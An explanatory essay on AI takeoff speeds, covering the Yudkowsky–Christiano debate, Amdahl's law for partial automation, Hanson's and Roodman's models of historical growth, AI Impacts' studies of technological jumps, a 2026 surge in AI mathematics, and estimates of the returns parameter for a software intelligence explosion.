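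If general intelligence depends on one simple idea that nobody has found, discovering it could take AI from far below human level to human level or beyond in a single jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* contrasts this with a path on which early systems speed up research a little, better ones speed it up more, and nearly human ones do most of the research. AI Impacts replies that large jumps have been rare even though people have invented many simple things. Current methods may also already contain the idea, in which case developers would mostly be waiting for more hardware, which tends to arrive gradually.

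Unused hardware could make a jump bigger but is unlikely to cause one. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which the world already has enough computers to run many powerful AI systems when somebody writes the software for the first. Thousands or millions of copies could start work almost at once. But most software can spread this quickly. A better audio player can run on every computer within days, without dramatic effects, because those computers already had a slightly worse one. Similarly, the total amount of useful work would jump only if the new AI system were far better than whatever the chips had been running before.

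AI Impacts says that the steep curve produced by AI improving AI is not strictly a discontinuity, though it could look like one to people living through it. It also doubted that this feedback loop would be strong, since feedback loops are common and few ever dominate events, but said that good quantitative models could change its mind. Such models now exist, and Chan and colleagues cite estimates from three areas of AI research that the feedback is strong enough to make progress accelerate.

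At a deployment threshold, a smoothly improving ability suddenly becomes much more valuable. For example, boats might improve for centuries before one can reach the next island. AI Impacts argues that people who see a valuable threshold ahead will spend more to reach it, which makes the gain more gradual. Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel at 500 metres per second, and bullets now travel at 100. Manufacturers will pay to develop a much faster and much more expensive gun. Bullet speed may then jump, but the value buyers get for their money need not. The argument works only if manufacturers know about the threshold beforehand, the assumption Yudkowsky rejects in premise 3.

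People differ widely in skill, and machines catch up with them at different times in different tasks. Matching human ability may therefore not be a threshold of this kind, even though it would let an employer replace a person with a machine.

### Uneven abilities and the last tasks

AI gets better at some tasks sooner than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a test of AI research engineering in which AI agents beat people at two-hour tasks but succeeded less often than people at eight-hour ones. Real research also involves vague goals, and learning whether a new method has helped can take a long time. As models improve, companies hand over one kind of task after another, so automation happens gradually.

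Earlier automation worked in a similar way. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) studied important sectors of the American economy and found that, within a given task, the productivity of machines had grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automating a task therefore helped mainly by moving it from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. The tasks people still do then hold back the rest. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. It concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines do the vast majority of such tasks.

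A simple formula gives the size of the effect when tasks are fully serial, so that each must finish before the next begins. It is known as Amdahl's law and comes from computer design, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people who work with AI. If AI does a share p of the work, and does it s times as fast as people, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A research project might have ten stages of ten days each. If AI learns to do nine of them almost instantly, p is 0.9 and s is very large. The project then takes about ten days instead of a hundred, a tenfold speed-up. Speeding up those nine stages further barely helps, because almost all the remaining time is in the tenth. If AI then learns to do the tenth stage in one day, the project takes about one day, and the speed-up rises to about a hundredfold.

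| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast as people | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

Automating the last tenth of the work produces a huge gain only if AI is already very fast at everything else. If AI is ten times as fast as people, automating the last tenth only raises the overall speed-up from 5.3 times to 10 times.

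AI Impacts discusses a version of the argument for a jump. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough in every situation to replace a driver, it may be far better than any person at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly. One reply is that people can use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers already do with computer navigation. But this does not work for every strength, since a human driver cannot use the very fast reactions of a computer that steers badly.

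Christiano gives a more general reason to expect no jump at full automation. By the time people leave a process, they will be adding only a modest improvement to what the machines could do alone. A company that waits ten days for a human decision can instead accept a slightly worse one from an AI system immediately, and many will do so once the delay does more harm than the mistakes would. This argument applies only where a worse substitute is allowed, so it fails where a law or a company rule requires a person's approval. Christiano acknowledges that a very fast takeoff would be likely if people refused for other reasons to let AI speed up AI research, and then one day changed their minds.

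The last stage is also rarely a single task. If it consists of many small tasks, AI can take them over one at a time. If AI does its share instantly and the human share keeps halving, the speed-up doubles with each halving, from 10 to 20 to 40, without a jump. Going from no automation to a tenfold speed-up takes about 3.3 halvings. If each halving takes a year, the transition lasts more than three years, and if each takes six months, it lasts about twenty months.

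Slow automation of the final tasks could also prevent a large acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that if the share of tasks only people can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks come to account for most of the cost of research and eventually set its pace. Besides a wider range of abilities, acceleration requires a growing supply of automated researchers, which in turn requires more effective compute. Chan and colleagues conclude from indirect evidence that hard tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion if automation advances quickly enough. They know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as long experiments, would limit the explosion.

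### How much smoothness this establishes

Christiano's argument makes a smooth transition the better guess as long as developers spend heavily on the research that matters, partial systems are useful, and people are allowed to use them. AI research inside large companies meets these conditions fairly well. The wider economy meets them less well, so a gradual acceleration in AI is easier to defend than one in world output. Yudkowsky's examples show that a neglected idea or the sudden removal of a rule could still cause a jump.

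The argument also doesn't give a timescale. It implies that weaker systems come first and have large effects, but they could precede stronger systems by a decade or a month. Christiano based his figure on the pace of AI progress at the time, with AI becoming twice as useful in roughly a year. In one sketch from the exchange, AI's output doubles once a year until AI takes over the research. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example, and within eleven months of the handover progress is sixteen times faster than before. Christiano thought this was unlikely to happen without earlier effects on the physical economy.

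Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky's and Christiano's estimates overlap. Yudkowsky had said that the step from subhuman to superhuman AI might take two hours or a couple of years. Christiano expected about a couple of years and ruled out two hours. Much of their remaining disagreement was about the extent to which weaker AI would already have changed the world when that step began.

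## What history shows about growth and sudden jumps

Economic growth has sped up before. The world economy took hundreds of thousands of years to double in the time of hunter-gatherers, but its most recent doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Some researchers think growth stayed steady for long periods and occasionally switched to a much faster rate. Others think it has sped up all along because a larger economy grows faster. Another acceleration would fit either view, but a switch could take only weeks or months, while a gradual acceleration would take decades.

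### Growth in separate modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the past two million years as a series of switches between modes of economic growth, each with a constant doubling time. He started with the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world output back to one million BC, which were based mainly on population figures, and replaced the oldest with newer estimates that draw on genetic evidence. Three modes fit the resulting 54 data points with an average error of 1.7 per cent.

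| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the larger part of the economy | Speed compared with the previous mode | Time it took to replace the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times | about 2,400 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 | about 140 times | about 430 years |

Hanson combined the output of an old mode, x, with that of a new mode, y, by the formula

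C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here C is total output, and the new mode takes over more sharply when a is larger. With a = 1, the modes add up like two separate sectors. Hanson's best fit has a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and a = 0.094 for industry. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and workers, so farming displaced hunting. Better farming freed workers for factories, and industrial methods improved farming, so industry and the older economy helped each other.

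The last column of the table follows from this formula. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight is y^a/(x^a + y^a). This weight rises from 10 to 90 per cent in about 4.4/(a × d) years, where d is the gap between the two annual growth rates (about 0.11 for industry). Farming took over within about three of its own doubling times, whereas industry takes nearly seventy of its own.

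If the next mode were faster by a similar factor, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the final version of the paper, Hanson concluded that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time of days. For a new doubling time of two weeks, the formula implies that growth would rise from double to ten times its old rate in less than three weeks if the switch were as sharp as the one to farming, or in about sixteen months if it were as gradual as the one to industry. Both would be fast by the two-year standard, though the growth rate would rise continuously.

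People might still see such a switch coming. On Hanson's account, a new mode starts as a small sector that already grows at its own fast rate. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Someone who had recognised how important science was could have guessed how fast the whole economy would later grow.

However, Hanson based this forecast on only two changes of economic mode, plus an earlier change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. The result also depends on the formula. When Hanson simply added the modes together, fitting the data required a fourth mode, and the next doubling time came out anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. The industrial mode has also grown more slowly than the 5 to 6 per cent a year that Hanson's fit implies for 2000 to 2019.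 The economy took those nineteen years to double, which means it grew by less than 4 per cent a year.

### One accelerating curve

Kremer (1993), in *Population growth and technological change*, gave a reason for growth to speed up without any switch. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so a larger population, which has more inventors, improves technology faster for everybody. For most of history, technology also limited how many people the land could support, so better technology led to more people. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size:

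dP/dt = cP²

P is the population and c is a constant. The solution is a hyperbolic curve like the one in Solomonoff's example.

Kremer found that population did grow in this way over most of history. The curve alone can't show that population size was the cause, because many other things changed over the same millennia, so Kremer also compared societies that had no way to share technology with one another. Those that started with larger populations had faster technological change and population growth.

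David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. His model, described in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), includes random shocks, such as plagues, that can delay or hasten growth. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), estimates that the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, so each doubling of output tended to raise the growth rate by about 46 per cent.

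Roodman uses simple numbers to show how ordinary economics can produce this acceleration. In his example, labour, capital, skills and technology each start at 1 unit, and the economy produces 1 unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. The extra labour, capital and skills double output, and the better technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Four times as much output pays for four times as much investment, so each input then rises by 4, from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, to 36. Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however large the economy becomes.

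On Roodman's curve, output reaches infinity in 2047, give or take sixteen years. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and theirs reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Roodman treats an infinite forecast as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as the time new inventions take to spread or the natural resources a growing economy can exhaust. When Roodman added limited resources to a simulation, the explosion in output ended in a collapse.

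Even taken literally, the curve implies a much slower change than Hanson's modes do. Without the random shocks, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before 2047. Starting from 2019, the growth rate would take about 25 years to increase tenfold.

| | Separate modes (Hanson) | One curve (Roodman) |
|---|---|---|
| Why growth speeds up | A faster way of producing takes over | A larger economy produces more ideas |
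| Growth between accelerations | Steady for long periods | Always speeding up |
| Time from double to ten times the earlier rate | 3 weeks to 16 months | about 11 years |
| 4-year doubling before the first 1-year doubling | No: fast | Yes: slow |

Hanson's modes fit the data better than a hyperbolic curve, which had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. But the modes involve eight adjustable numbers and the curve only three, so a better fit was likely. Roodman ran a more informative check by fitting the model, for each date, only to earlier data and then simulating what might come next. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the simulations in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. Three such results in a row are strong evidence that the industrial revolution was more sudden than the model predicts. Since 1990, by contrast, growth has been slower than it predicts.

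### Whether the acceleration has stopped

The ancient figures are partly guesses. Most people lived close to subsistence before 1800, so researchers estimate early output by multiplying population by a nearly fixed income per person. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people times $400 each. Ancient China and Rome held censuses, but for most places and periods historians have much less evidence. Kremer, Roodman and the series Hanson used all draw on the same historical atlas of population, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

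These errors can't explain away the acceleration. If output had always doubled every nineteen years, it would have been at Roodman's level for 10,000 BC as recently as the 1720s. But they make it hard to tell a series of steps from a smooth curve, because that depends on when each change happened and how long it took.

Another objection is that growth in the richest countries stopped accelerating long ago. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) notes that output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Some economists doubt that growth keeps up even a constant percentage rate. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and equipment, rises by roughly equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages, so its growth rate slowly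 falls. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) reached the same conclusion and found that professional forecasters' predictions fit this pattern too. In Philippon's long-run data, the yearly gains became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. These increases look more like Hanson's steps than Roodman's curve, though there has been no step since 1930.

Davidson explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. For thousands of years, more ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they became richer, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output no longer led to more inventors, so the feedback loop ended. Growth then settled at a steady rate because the number of researchers kept rising while new ideas became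 harder to find.

AI could restore the loop if it can replace people in both ordinary production and research. More ideas would then lead to more output, more output would fund more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas. Davidson concludes that growth of more than 30 per cent a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Davidson also finds stagnation plausible, because slower population growth would eventually slow the growth in the number of researchers.

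This is a good answer to the objection that steady growth must continue, because it identifies what made growth steady and how that could change. It doesn't show that AI will be able to replace people so widely, or how long the transition would take. The old loop depended on births, and a child takes many years to become an inventor, whereas a company can start another copy of an AI system as soon as it has the chips. If the loop returns, it could run much faster than it did before 1880.

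### Past accelerations and the doubling test

Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over 4 years before it first doubles in 1 year. The same test can be applied to longer periods. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looks for past cases that failed it, in which output doubled in n years without having doubled earlier within 4n years.

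AI Impacts found two cases in which output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The industrial revolution is not an exception of this kind, because output had already been doubling at intermediate speeds. Growth after 1300 almost qualifies. Output doubled in 300 years and had not doubled in the 1,200 years immediately before, but it had doubled in an earlier 1,200-year period.

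A fast takeoff by this test would have precedents, but they come from the least reliable part of the record. AI Impacts used estimates listed on Wikipedia, most of them De Long's, and the prehistoric ones are thousands of years apart. The evidence for the older case is especially weak. In the last 15,000 years of the preceding period, output grew by only about a third of the amount needed for a doubling, which makes an earlier doubling within 24,000 years unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Hanson's fit also has a sharp change to farming and a gradual one to industry, but it relies on much of the same data.

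### Jumps in individual technologies

World output depends on thousands of technologies, so it can rise smoothly even if some of them improve suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) covers 38 measures of progress, from the speed of Atlantic crossings to the strength of explosives. Staff and members of the public suggested inventions that might have caused jumps, and the researchers then looked for measures with usable historical data.

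AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, as in Grace's definition, and subtracted the time since the previous data point. If 100 years' worth of progress happened in five years, the jump was 95 years. AI Impacts classed jumps of 100 years or more as large, and judged separately whether the earlier trend was clear enough for a jump to stand out.

By these standards, ten events caused large and clear jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them and suggests causes.

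| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | about 2,100 | A new technology replaced ships |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height a man-made object reached | about 230 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 350 | Aircraft finally had the range |
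| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | about 7,000 | New physics and heavy spending |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature for superconduction | 140 | An unexpected type of material |

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The first successful aeroplane, in 1903, flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that ocean liners averaged by 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. But aeroplanes kept getting faster for sixteen years before one could fly the distance of about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record for the fastest crossing jumped. Anyone who had followed the speed and range of aircraft could have predicted the jump.

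Other jumps depend on the choice of measure or trend. The 1858 telegraph was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Warships had been growing along a roughly hyperbolic curve, and if ships in general followed that trend, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of it.

Jumps were most common in features of products, such as ship size or building height. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other measures. Features that are not a product's main purpose also jumped more often than its overall performance. This fits Christiano's argument that sustained effort to improve something makes progress smoother. The ratings of chess programs, which many people worked hard to raise, had no jumps of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

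Grace also found that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which superconductors worked had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after the 1987 discovery it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes this link as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterward.

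### How choosing famous cases affects the count

AI Impacts found large, clear jumps in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent. It treats this figure as a loose upper limit on the chance of a jump in an ordinary technology, because it deliberately looked where jumps seemed likely. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 technologies had a large jump, and that people remember 30 of those 50 and suggest them for study, along with 10 of the other 950. The study would find jumps in 30 of its 40 cases, or 75 per cent, although the true share is 5 per cent.

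*A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay on LessWrong, starts instead from 50 technologies in a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. The essay counts 12 of them (24 per cent) as having had a big jump. If closer study confirmed only a third of these, the share would fall to about 8 per cent. The ratings come from one person's reading, mostly of Wikipedia articles, so they are less careful than AI Impacts' measurements. In a comment on the essay, a member of the AI Impacts team said the group had investigated eight of the same technologies. The essay had rated seven of them as having had a big jump, but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three.

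The Wikipedia list has its own bias, since a technology usually has to become important before anyone lists it. Some entries, such as robotics, also cover many separate technologies, any of which could have jumped. AI is similarly broad. As another commenter argued, it has many important abilities, and a jump in one could matter even if standard test scores rose smoothly.

Even in trends chosen because they might contain jumps, large and clear jumps accounted for only about 14 per cent of total progress. Grace nevertheless concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought. The evidence makes a large jump in any particular measure of AI unlikely in a given year, but specific evidence about AI could outweigh this historical evidence.

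### AI mathematics in 2026

In late 2025, AI systems were good at mathematics but had solved no famous open problem on their own. According to The Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 '100년 난제' 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), they had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2024 and gold-medal standard in 2025. The mathematician Kyu-Hwan Lee compared them to a bright graduate student. That November, an AI system proved one version of a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed decades earlier. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, called the result impressive. But he also said, as quoted in Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025), that the system had proved the easier version, which was about as hard as a contest problem.

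A year later, AI had helped solve the most famous problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* traces the six months before that result. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians verified it by computer the next day.

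AI Impacts' method needs a measure of progress and an earlier trend, and mathematics has no obvious measure. One candidate is the number of solved Millennium Prize Problems, the seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Only one had been solved by the start of 2026. Navier–Stokes and Riemann were then solved within about three months, which is roughly fifty years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts would not count this as a clear jump, because one earlier solution is hardly a trend. Christiano gave a broader estimate, based on his own judgement rather than a count. In a November lecture, he argued that the advances of October alone surpassed those of the previous decade (BetaKit, 2026), which would be a jump of about ten years. Both figures are well below the hundred years that AI Impacts requires for a large jump.

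The proof was also a great surprise given experts' forecasts. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that people and AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, and skilled forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. But the surprise could be due to bad forecasts rather than a break in the trend.

Much of the surge looks like a rising ability that crossed a threshold, as aircraft did in 1919. For years, AI got better at problems that people had already solved, and none of this progress counted as new mathematics. Once models could solve research problems, there were thousands of open ones to work on. OpenAI also released 706 results on one day but may have found them over a longer period, which would make progress look more sudden than it was.

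The ability also seems to have risen very quickly. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, an important step toward the full hypothesis, on 6 October. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called that result "a colossal shock" and the full proof several orders of magnitude more shocking. The weaker result came first, as Christiano's argument for smoothness predicts, but only about six weeks before the full proof. Nobody has a scale of difficulty that runs from contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis, so we can't tell whether AI kept to its earlier trend. The difference may not have mattered much to people outside the companies, since six weeks gave them little time to prepare.

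It is also unclear how long the new pace will last. A decade's advances in one month would be about 120 times the old rate. Some of this speed may come from solving a backlog of problems that were just within the models' reach. If so, progress will slow once the models have solved those, unless the models keep improving.

Christiano sees the surge as a precedent for machine learning research, the work that produces better AI. He told his audience that the natural question was what would happen if "the same thing" occurred there. He considers the two fields similar, and much of the work in both is reasoning that a model can do on a computer. Machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but it attracts far more money because the leading AI companies are trying to automate it. He expects AI to begin automating AI research as it has mathematics, and AI capabilities to improve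 much faster within a year or two as a result (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). In an interview summarised in thezvi (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he said that AI's performance in mathematics and computer science was one of two recent developments that had greatly changed his view of how fast progress could be.

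Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability to prove such theorems doesn't carry over to much beyond mathematics and programming. That would limit what the surge implies for the wider economy more than for AI research, which consists largely of mathematics and programming. A bigger difference between mathematics and AI research is that a computer can check a finished proof without any experiment, whereas researchers usually have to try a new training method on a model to find out whether it works. AI research could speed up the way mathematics did only if researchers can test most new ideas cheaply, or if better reasoning greatly reduces the number of experiments they need.

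## Theory: when AI that improves AI speeds itself up

When AI does AI research, each improvement increases the available research effort but also makes the next improvement harder to find. Progress speeds up if the added effort outweighs the added difficulty.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an imaginary research group. It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down even though the group keeps growing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress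 speeds up. If each takes exactly twice as many, every doubling takes two months.

### The growth equation

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to describe technology in general. For AI software, it becomes

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the quality of the software, R is research effort and c is a constant. Software counts as twice as good if the same chips can do twice as much research with it, either because each AI researcher needs half the computation or because each is more capable. The exponent λ, which lies between 0 and 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by about half. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.3, each doubling of the software lowers the growth rate by about a fifth for the same effort.

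Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research effort is then proportional to S, so S can take the place of R, with a new value for the constant:

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)

The returns parameter r is the ratio λ/β. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each round of progress is slower than the last.

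Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because it also describes what happened when people did it. Suppose that effort and software both grew at steady percentage rates. The boost from rising effort must then have exactly offset the drag from harder ideas, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

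If software doubled three times while total effort doubled twice, r is 1.5. Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which also exceeds 1 when progress accelerates but usually has a different value.

### How fast progress becomes when r is above 1

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates. How quickly it accelerates depends on the gap between λ and β, and on how fast the software is already improving when AI takes over. In the table, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling after the handover takes six months.

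| β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Doublings in two years | Time until progress is ten times faster than at the handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 52% longer | 2.7 | Never |
| 0.6 | 1 | The same | 4 | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 4.5 | 6.7 years |
| 0.3 | 2 | 19% shorter | 6.7 | 2.4 years |

When r is 1.2, the software becomes about 23 times better in two years, compared with 16 times when r is exactly 1. The feedback loop is accelerating, but an observer with noisy data could easily mistake it for steady growth. Even when r is 2, progress takes more than two years to become ten times faster.

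Two loops with the same r can also accelerate at different speeds if λ differs. If AI researchers duplicated none of one another's work, λ would be 1. With r still at 1.2, the tenfold rise would then take about four years instead of nearly seven. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last, which requires an r of about 3 if λ is 0.6.

All these times are proportional to the length of the first doubling. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, and guesses that a huge number of AIs doing research might cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the doubling time fell to one month at the handover, progress would be nearly six times faster than before. It would reach ten times the old pace about six months later if r were 1.2, and in under three months if r were 2. The initial speedup from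 so many more researchers could therefore matter more than r for whether the transition takes less than two years.

That gain could also produce a short burst of fast progress when r is below 1. Forethought considers an extreme case in which r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days, so progress starts at about twenty times its old pace. The first year then brings about 5 years' worth of progress, the second about 1.5 years' worth, and the third about 1 year's worth.

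### Estimates of r

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI made several of the estimates that later work relies on. For image recognition, they compared how quickly the computation needed to train a system fell with how quickly the number of researchers grew. The researchers they counted were those who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Their median estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They also estimated r at about 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a way of finding the best plan under a set of limits) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

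Forethought adjusts figures like these upwards because they leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which might double r. The figures also leave out most new abilities, as opposed to old abilities achieved with less compute, and including these might double r again. Forethought's best guess is that r is between about 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 after allowing for a fixed supply of chips.

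In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) write that experts disagree wildly about how far the feedback would go. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI includes Ho and Whitfill's own estimates, alongside others from the literature, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Source | Central estimate of r | Range | What it covers |
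|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Chess programs |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Running and training AI models |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Forethought | None given | 1–4 | Several fields, adjusted upwards |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates are also not independent, because they rely on much of the same data about image recognition and language models.

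The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), he questioned whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away. He estimated that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at about 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

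The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also estimated a model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But that only means β is above zero, which Forethought and Tadepalli also assume. Progress can still accelerate if β is smaller than λ.

### Why the estimates disagree

An estimate of r is the ratio of two uncertain growth rates. Tadepalli collects four measures of growth in software efficiency and several of growth in research effort. The table shows the r implied by each combination of the four efficiency measures with three of the effort measures.

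| Growth in software efficiency | Effort = staff at leading companies (1.24 doublings a year) | Effort = staff and chips for experiments (1.66) | Effort = staff across the sector (0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on a science test (1.69 doublings a year) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Computation needed to train a language model to a fixed standard (1.43) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
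| Computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard (1.33) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Training gains that do not depend on the size of the model (0.13) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Estimates of r differ by a factor of about five depending on how research effort is measured. Staff numbers have more than doubled each year at the leading companies but have grown by only about 23 per cent a year across the sector. The leading companies' staff numbers are the better measure if most of the important ideas come from inside those companies. If they draw heavily on ideas from elsewhere, their own hiring overstates how much extra effort went into each improvement, which makes the estimate of r too low.

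The bottom row makes an even larger difference. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of AI model with and without particular innovations, and estimated how much computation each innovation would save in the largest training runs. They could account for a gain of about 6,900 times between 2012 and 2023. Of this, a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, and only about 2.6 from changes that help small models as much as large ones. Much of the apparent improvement in software may therefore have depended on companies buying more chips. If so, software could improve far more slowly on a fixed stock of chips than it has in the past.

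The measurements also cover different periods. Tadepalli's staff figures begin in late 2022, his data on the cost of running models cover April 2024 to November 2025, and some of his data on training go back to 2012. His central estimate of 1.07 gives half the weight to the cost of running models, because that cost determines how many AI researchers a company can afford to run, and splits the other half equally among the three training measures.

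Another source of disagreement is how much of the research AI already does. r describes a loop in which AI does all of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead calculates a loop's strength by multiplying the effects along it. Suppose that making software 10 per cent better adds only 2 per cent to total research effort today, because people still do most of the work. Each 1 per cent of improvement then adds 0.2 per cent to research effort, and the loop sustains itself only if 0.2 times r is above 1. If r is 1.5, the product is 0.3, far too weak. As AI takes over more of the work, the 0.2 rises towards 1, and with r still at 1.5, the loop could begin to accelerate when that figure reaches about two thirds.

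A rough calculation in the same paper suggests that feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. This is compatible with r above 1. The paper also distinguishes narrow abilities from broad ones. AI might get better at the tests that AI companies optimise for without getting much better at other valuable work, and a feedback loop that improved only test performance would do little to speed up technology in general.

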